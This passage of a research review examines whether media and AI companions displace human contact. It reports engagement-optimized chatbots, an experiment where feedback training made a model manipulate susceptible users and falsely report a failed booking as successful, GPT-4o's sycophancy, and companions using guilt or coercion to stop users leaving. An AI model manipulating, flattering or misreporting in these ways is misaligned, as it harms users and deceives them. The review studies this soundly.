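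In an earlier draft, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2018) reported that fast internet had also reduced trips to the cinema, concerts and the theater, as they explained in the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Internet Displace Social Capital?*. In the published version, the cinema estimate still suggests a reduction, but it is too imprecise to count as a finding. Neither version shows a clear effect on meeting friends.

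In the British results, living 1.8 kilometers closer raised the share of people who reported having broadband by only about 0.9 points, yet it lowered participation in organizations by 1.3 points. New broadband users alone can't account for the larger drop. The estimate makes sense only if faster connections also changed how existing users spent their evenings, or if people misreported what kind of connection they had. Both are plausible, and Geraci and colleagues note that many customers didn't know whether their connection was really broadband. This mismatch is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

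A similar accident in East Germany produced no sign of harm. After reunification, the state telephone company installed the most advanced fiber-optic system of the time in 213 areas, covering 11% of East German households. The system was incompatible with DSL, which later brought broadband to most German homes, so these areas got fast internet last. *Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) compared about 3,000 people inside and outside these areas. By 2008, those who had lived in a fiber area in 2001 were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband at home.

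People in the fiber areas fell behind by 0.11 standard deviations on an index that combined cultural outings, socializing, volunteering and political engagement. They should have stayed more active if broadband displaced social life. (A standard deviation, or SD, is a measure of how much people differ on an outcome, and 0.1 SD is a small effect.) Scaling this difference up to the effect of having broadband gives a gain of 1.3 SD, which is too large to believe, and the margin of error runs from a small loss to a very large gain.

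It is uncertain even whether the East German effect is positive or negative. In 2001, before broadband, people in the fiber areas scored somewhat higher on nearly all the measures, and significantly higher on interest in politics. This is also the only single measure on which broadband later appears to have a significant benefit. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from scores in the fiber areas falling back toward the average. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, supplied the data on the fiber areas and paid for part of the research.

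Bauernschuster and colleagues have firmer evidence from a simpler comparison, which followed people across all of Germany from 2001 to 2008. Those who got broadband volunteered and went to the theater and cinema slightly more often than those who didn't. How often they socialized with friends and relatives did not change significantly. The comparison accounts for lasting differences in personality, but some people might have ordered broadband just as their lives were getting busier for other reasons. Still, if broadband had seriously damaged German social life, the damage should have appeared in these results.

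To explain why broadband would reduce volunteering in Britain but not in Germany, Geraci and colleagues point to surveys from the early 2000s in which Germans were already more involved in civic life. Germans also used the internet more for keeping in touch and following public affairs, while Britons used it more for shopping, games and other private entertainment. This explanation was made after the fact and is based on only two countries, but it fits the idea that what people do online matters more than whether they are online. If so, a product designed for solitary entertainment would be more worrying than a general-purpose internet connection.

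### Why friends may be harder to displace

Time with friends held up better than organized groups in most of these studies. The British estimate makes it unlikely that the share of people who regularly meet friends fell by more than about 0.9 percentage points. The German comparison showed no clear effect. Among the young American men whom Aguiar and colleagues studied, socializing changed only slightly while gaming grew. In Java, however, villagers with better television reception reported somewhat fewer visits to and from friends and neighbors, though not in every version of the analysis. The drop was largest for visits involving homes without a television, perhaps because people who owned one preferred to stay in and watch it.

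Geraci and colleagues describe the difference using the political scientist Robert Putnam's terms. Organizations create "bridging" ties between people from different backgrounds, while friendships are "bonding" ties between people who already know each other well. The difference may also have a practical cause, since a committee meets on a fixed evening and can usually manage without one member, while a friend will notice an absence and can suggest another day.

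The British evidence on friends is limited, though, because the researchers counted only whether people met friends at least once or twice a week. Someone who cut back from four evenings to two would not show up as a change. The questions also stopped in 2008, before most British adults used social media; even in 2011, only 45% did.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) later measured the trade-off more directly with a deactivation study, in which researchers pay or require randomly chosen users to stop using a product to see what changes. Others have since tried this with AI. Participants gave up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. They didn't fill the hour with other websites, so their total online activity fell. They spent more time socializing with family and friends, but also more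 time watching television alone, and they reported being happier.

Because people were randomly assigned to leave Facebook, this is good evidence that social media can displace time with people. But the displacement was only partial, since some of the freed time went to another screen.

The experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left Facebook at once, because most of each participant's friends were still on it. If those friends had left too, they might have been easier or harder to see. Four weeks is also too short to learn much about the effect on friendships, since people can neglect a friend for a month without losing the friendship.

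None of the broadband studies isolates the effect of smartphones. In Germany, only 8% of mobile phone users had one as late as 2010. Home broadband competes with going out, but people can also use smartphones while they are with others. The British and German surveys, like the time diaries, would miss any attention this takes away from the people they are with. The Facebook experiment took place when smartphones were common, but it removed only one service, and participants kept their phones.

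AI companions could also break the pattern. Television offers little of what people want from a close friend, such as being listened to, and early broadband offered it mainly by connecting people with one another, whereas an AI companion offers a version of it directly. If friendships survived the older technologies because those were poor substitutes, there is little reason to assume they would survive a better one. But friendships may be better protected if they lasted because friends make demands on each other and notice when someone disappears.

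### Do the effects last?

The losses in organized groups seem to last for years. Private television had been available in the Javanese villages for about a decade when Olken's surveyors arrived. In Britain, the drop in participation for a typical difference in distance was 4.9% in 2005–8 and still 4.1% in 2010–17, although the effect on volunteering was no longer clear by then.

The internet's apparent effect on loneliness was much shorter-lived. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access, and recorded how much they used the internet. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Among those who used the internet more, family communication declined, social circles shrank, and loneliness and depression increased. The researchers called this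 a paradox because people were using the internet heavily to communicate.

Everyone in the study had received internet access, so the researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones. They adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, but they couldn't rule out that something else, such as losing a job, had both made people lonelier and led them to use the internet more.

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, nearly three years after about half of the participants had first gone online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that heavier internet use was by then no longer linked to growing loneliness and was now linked to falling depression. Of the earlier harmful links, only the one with stress remained. The journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, followed in 2002.

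Kiesler and colleagues also tried to run an experiment with people who had just bought a computer. They gave half of them free internet access and the other half money, but within six months 94% of the first group had internet access and 84% of the second had bought it themselves. Because the groups now barely differed in access, the researchers went back to comparing heavier and lighter users, and added a group of people who had just bought televisions. Over the following year, heavier internet users increased their face-to-face time with friends and family by more than lighter users did. As people got online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

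The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Few of the Pittsburgh families' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so time online may have been time away from them, whereas by 1998 the families could reach many more of them by email. Or people may have learned to fit the internet into their lives. Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following one group over time can't separate the two. The difference matters for AI companions because people could get used to them, as they may have got used to the internet, but a companion doesn't become a better way to reach friends when those friends start using companions too.

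In the second study, outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier, a difference hidden by the average. Kiesler and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" pattern. Kraut told the New York Times that internet use seemed to hurt introverts' social connectedness (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

Later results for older people were more positive on average. Yu, Wu and Chi (2020) found that internet users in three waves of the US Health and Retirement Study, from 2006 to 2014, had more frequent contact with family and friends and were less lonely. Like the Pittsburgh results, these are correlations, and older people who are healthy enough to see their friends may also be more likely to go online.

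## What changes when a companion is optimized for engagement?

Training a companion on its users' behavior makes people talk to it for longer and come back more often, as Chai and Meta have both found in tests on their own users. Training on user feedback can also make an AI flatter people, and in simulations it has produced models that manipulate the few users who reward them for it. The effect on the rest of users' lives is much less certain, because the companies measured only what people did in the app. It also isn't clear that engagement is profitable, since Character.AI had millions of users and went bankrupt in October 2026.

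A companion can give each user a different reply, and the company can record what the user does next. Television stations could change their schedules when ratings fell, but they couldn't optimize for each viewer because they broadcast the same program to everyone.

### How the training loop works

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, gave an early and unusually full description of how to optimize a chatbot for engagement. They tested their method on Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

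The loop starts with logged conversations, which Chai turned into 50 million examples, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. The researchers labeled these replies automatically. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a chat with ten replies, the first eight would count and the last two would not. Under another rule, a reply counted as engaging unless the user pressed a button to get a different one.

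The researchers then trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that estimates how likely a new reply is to be engaging:

$$R(r)=P(\text{engaging}\mid r,\ \text{conversation so far})$$

Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest $R$. This selection did not change the chatbot itself. A company can also retrain the chatbot on high-scoring replies, collect new conversations and repeat the process, which Irvine and colleagues planned to do next.

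The last step is to compare versions on live users. Chai randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with either no reward model or one of three reward models, and measured retention as the share of users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
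| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with margins of about 4.5 points either way, and Irvine and colleagues did not publish the underlying rates. If 10 in 100 new users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, for example, the best version would have kept 13.

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened chats the most brought back the fewest users. Avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention more than prolonging the conversation did, so part of what companies call engagement optimization is making the replies better. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which gives an advantage to apps that already have many users.

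### Meta's larger version

Meta has since used a larger training loop for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them developed after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. Meta used those choices to train the main reward model, then retrained the companion to produce replies that scored well on it.

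Meta tested each new version by giving it to a random group of users for a week while another group kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions increased both the share of days on which people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and the amount of use among those who used them, by up to 19.4%. Some of the increase may be due to novelty, since a week is short, but Chai's retention gains grew over the whole month.

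The eighth version failed because Meta had optimized it too hard. Its replies scored higher on the reward model than the previous version's in 71% of comparisons on user conversations, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%. The companion had moved toward replies that scored well without being more engaging, and it used far too many emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning. A reward model only approximates what users like, so optimizing harder for its scores can reduce the engagement the company is trying to increase.

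Nie and colleagues also decided against training directly on users' reactions. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the companion was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on those ratings came to favor flattery. Meta used thumbs-up ratings, and whether the user continued within ten minutes, only to help select training examples.

### When the most engaging reply isn't the best one

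Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she feels too tired for a friend's birthday dinner. The companion drafts two replies. One suggests she go for an hour and talk about it tomorrow. The other says she deserves a quiet night and asks about the argument with her sister she mentioned on Sunday. The numbers below are invented.

| | "Go for an hour" | "Stay in and tell me more" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she keeps talking tonight | 30% | 80% |
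| Chance she opens the app tomorrow | 50% | 45% |
| Chance she goes to the dinner | 60% | 15% |

A reward model that predicts whether she keeps talking will score the second reply higher, while one that predicts whether she returns tomorrow will narrowly favor the first. The choice of label matters a great deal, and Chai's results suggest that the two can diverge in practice. Neither model measures whether she goes to the dinner, because the company has no record of it. If she does go, it will be because the more engaging reply also happened to encourage her to.

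If she were ill, staying in might be the better choice. For many messages, such as a request for a joke, the reply that keeps the user in the app is probably also the one that serves her best. The two conflict when she would be better off leaving the app. In those moments, retraining on millions of labeled replies would make the replies that keep her there more common, even if nobody at the company wanted to keep people from their friends.

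### Manipulating the few who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a small open model that already had safety training. The researchers put it through repeated rounds of simulated conversation, in which other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model toward the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

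In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by things like drugs or violence. When all the users liked encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then reduced that share to 2%. The trained model identified those users from clues in their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

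When a model is trained on user ratings, it scores higher if it can tell which users rate good advice highest, as most do, and which few prefer harmful encouragement, and then treat them differently. Tests on live users could easily miss this behavior. If the share of good ratings among the susceptible 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the overall share would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which the company would see as a small improvement.

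The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead.

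The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behavior. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and the ratings measured approval rather than time spent. So the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it has done so in companion apps. However, a companion that remembers months of conversation would have far more clues about who is susceptible than these models had.

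### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

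Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

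*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), links the decision more directly to engagement. Four OpenAI employees said that users in the trial had been more likely to return to this version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going.

Users complained at once, which suggests that blatant flattery is partly self-correcting. But OpenAI reverted to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called too sycophantic. In August the company released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users said it felt colder. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI told the reporters that it aims for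 "healthy engagement" and that people returning is a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

That argument is reasonable for a tool, since people come back to things that help them. It is weaker for a confidant, because people may also come back to something that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's later analysis found signs of "potentially heightened" emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. That is too few to change an average noticeably, but at 800 million weekly users it would be about 1.2 million people.

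### How companions respond to goodbyes

The best evidence on companion apps themselves concerns how they respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two people judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

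| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing an attempt to physically stop them from leaving. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which shows that a companion can operate without them.

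De Freitas and colleagues see these replies as a way to keep people on the app, but their audit does not show what caused them. Engagement training is one possibility, though Chai, which has published a description of its engagement training, had the lowest rate of the five. The replies could also come from how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and creators may have written some of these to be possessive with anyone.

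To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
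|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people kept talking. Three-quarters of the participants who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

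The second column is the best evidence that manipulation can backfire. People said they would be much more likely to quit an app whose companion grabbed them or claimed to need them. The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, had no such effect, and neither did the complaint about leaving early, the most common tactic in the audit. These are only stated intentions about an imaginary app. If people act on them, a company that tested its replies for retention would probably drop the coercive ones and keep the curiosity hooks.

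Companions' replies to goodbyes add little time to the average conversation. People stayed for 98 seconds after the "one more thing" message, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell. In two sets of companion conversations, about 12% included a goodbye. If companions answered 37% of those goodbyes with a tactic as effective as the best one, the average conversation would grow by about four seconds. Long chats include a goodbye more than half the time, so they might grow by perhaps 15 seconds. These estimates leave out anyone drawn into a much longer conversation, because the experiment stopped after ten extra minutes. Still, goodbye messages alone are very unlikely to cause mass social withdrawal.

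### Does keeping people talking pay?

Companion companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions and paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues argue that all of these benefit from longer engagement, but the incentives differ because every message costs the company computing power. If a user sends $m$ messages a month, each costs $c$ to answer, advertising brings in $a$ per message, and a subscription costs $s$ a month, the monthly profit from that user is roughly:

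$$\text{advertising: }(a-c)\,m \qquad\qquad \text{subscription: }s-c\,m$$

With advertising, each extra message adds profit as long as $a$ is larger than $c$, but with a flat subscription it loses money unless it makes the user more likely to renew. A subscription company therefore has reason to want users to renew next month, but little reason to prolong tonight's chat.

The audit offers weak support for this. The three apps with ads responded manipulatively to 43% of goodbyes on average, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, but Chai, one of the three, had a lower rate than either of those two. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between them. Subscriptions aren't necessarily safe either, since a user who feels unable to do without a companion is very likely to keep paying for it.

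Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, shows that a companion app can be heavily used and still unprofitable. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company described "a large and engaged user base" but said it could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every conversation.

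Legal trouble also contributed to the bankruptcy. Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Its efforts to make the product cheaper to run had not been enough.

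The bankruptcy is good evidence that heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit, but weaker evidence that the market will keep companions from spreading. When it filed, the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise wind it down. Even if one company closes, others can carry on. Meta can pay for its characters out of the rest of its business, and cheaper computing would lower $c$ for everyone.

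### From longer chats to less company

Because Chai and Meta assigned versions to users at random, their results are strong evidence that engagement training increases use. We can only infer whether the extra use reduces in-person time. Meta's best result, a 19.4% increase, would add about 12 minutes a day for someone who chats for an hour a day, assuming that Meta's measure tracks time (Nie and colleagues don't specify). Those minutes could replace time spent with friends, watching television or sleeping. People who gave up Facebook in the deactivation study spent only part of the freed time with others, so it would be surprising if all of a companion's extra minutes came from time with friends.

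Measuring only the time people spend with a companion could also miss the main effect. In his 2026 review, De Freitas argues that a companion that acts hurt or lonely appeals to people's urge to look after others. Users might then give the companion some of the care they would otherwise have given friends or family, and feel unkind leaving it. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, along with adolescents.

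So far this is a hypothesis. In the goodbye experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, although the theory would suggest that it should. But nobody is likely to feel much responsibility for a chatbot after 15 minutes. De Freitas says that researchers urgently need to study whether companions replace human contact. One way is to randomly vary how warmly an AI seeks a relationship and then track what happens to its users.

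## What do experiments show about AI use and human contact?

Two experiments suggest that AI use slightly reduces people's contact with each other. In France, adults asked to have a personal conversation with an AI every day ate dinner alone more often. In the United States, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks met more people face to face, even though they had used it mostly for tasks. Other trials found no clear change in contact, but most compared one kind of AI with another. Companions can relieve loneliness for a while, but in trials lasting several weeks they did no better than word games or a one-sentence diary. No trial assigned people to use AI for longer than four weeks, which is too short to show social withdrawal.

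### Does a companion relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable results. One experiment measured how lonely participants felt before and after a single session in which each talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched online videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. Participants had expected less relief than they got.

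The researchers then followed about 1,100 people for a week, some of whom talked to a companion every day. Loneliness among the companion users fell by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, according to the researchers' account in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Another experiment compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

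Asking people how lonely they feel just before and just after a chat may hint at the answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a single question afterward, and the companion still reduced loneliness. In an article by the journalist Chana Schoenberger, a marketing professor says the study showed that companions can deliver "momentary relief from loneliness". The result seems solid, but it only covers feelings close to the time of the chat, and someone could get that relief every evening and be just as lonely a month later.

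Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether the relief builds up over time. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li's team had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as an ideal friend might. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

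Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But the students expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also become an actual friend, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The comparison slightly favored the human partners, because the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting.

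Most of these students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they had a campus full of people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that companions could be more valuable for isolated people, such as some older adults. There is a little evidence for this. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined. Without a comparison group, though, a pilot can't show that the chatbot was responsible.

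A trial of a commercial companion also found no overall effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering things like belonging to a community), or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more and could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

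After one and two weeks, the Replika users expressed a stronger desire than the word-game players for company, support or someone to talk to. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Chatting may have briefly made people want more human contact, or made them more aware of what they lacked. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better. De Freitas notes in his review that, four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions hook nearly everyone who tries them, though these participants had not sought one out.

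### Does a warmer or more flattering AI do more harm?

An AI designed to form a relationship with its users makes them more attached to it, but doesn't seem to damage their social lives within a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly varied how warm a chatbot was toward 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

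To control the warmth precisely, the researchers altered the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes, called activations. They trained a steering vector $v$, a set of numbers that pushes the activations toward relationship-seeking replies, and added it to the activations $h$:

$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ set how warm or cold the chatbot was. At $\lambda=1$ it joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. At $\lambda=0$ it behaved as normal, and at $\lambda=-1$ it was cold and formal. Each participant used the chatbot at one of five values of $\lambda$ throughout. The table compares people who used the warm versions with those who used the cold ones.

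| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The warm chatbots lost most of their advantage in appeal over the month, while sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold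 one, one more person fits this description. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. The classification is based on the direction of two trends over a month and falls far short of a clinical diagnosis.

The social health measure combined loneliness with social connectedness. Given the margin of error, warmth is unlikely to have reduced social health by more than about 0.02 SD, which is very little. But everyone in this comparison talked to an AI, so the result can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

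Attachment and appeal both peaked at moderate warmth, around $\lambda=0.5$, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical leading model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on the same scale. A company that optimized for engagement would therefore probably make its product moderately warm rather than extremely affectionate. If it judged by people's first conversations, it would also overestimate how much they would like the warmth later. Meta's week-long tests would have captured only part of the decline in appeal.

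Flattery has a different effect from warmth. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Compared with the neutral-AI group, the sycophantic-AI group became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they did not spend less time with other people.

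The sycophantic AI seems to have changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the drop in satisfaction. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort, and made them feel less need to discuss the problem further.

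These results could be an early stage of withdrawal, since people who find their friends less satisfying might eventually see less of them, but they might also try harder to make better friends. Three weeks is too short to tell. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship. But people may also seek out flattery. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

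### Personal conversations every day

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) provide the clearest evidence that AI conversations can reduce human contact. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any generative AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. With 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov, it is by far the largest of these trials.

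The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out two opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people cope with their feelings and lead them to eat fewer meals alone and meet friends and relatives more often. Or the AI might become a convenient alternative to company, and the opposite would happen. The results supported the second prediction. People in the AI group ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family in person. They became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and had more depressive feelings.

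They nevertheless rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that relied on users' ratings would probably have missed the harm.

The effects may well be small. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a result can be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice in their lives. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants' own counts of the days they talked to an AI.

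The conversations lasted only a few minutes, so lost time is unlikely to explain the extra dinners alone. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to call someone or go out. Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this idea with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one. That counts against the grievance explanation, though a month of such conversations could have a different effect.

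There is more support for rumination. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 SD. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed assigned personal topics with ChatGPT were slightly lonelier after four weeks than people who chose their own topics. But none of the three trials assigned anyone to write about their problems without an AI, so the harm could come from dwelling on problems every day, with or without an AI.

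Fang and colleagues, in a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where participants had started on these measures.

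The researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so, as in the early Pittsburgh internet study, something else could have made people both lonelier and heavier users. This experiment also had no group without AI, so holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month across all nine conditions.

Because people were randomly assigned to voice or text, the experiment offers a rough check on whether longer use makes people less sociable. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text, so they should have socialized less if longer use had that effect. After adjusting for time spent, they seemed to socialize slightly more, though this could be chance. The check is weak because the voice itself changed how long people talked, which makes the adjustment hard to interpret, and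 because about two extra minutes a day is too little to displace much other activity.

### Giving up an AI used for tasks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and had people stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Having the second group give up AI for a day made the two groups' experience of the study more alike and was meant to discourage people from dropping out.

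Effects below are in standard deviations, and compare the change in the 14-day group with the change in the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | No |
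| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

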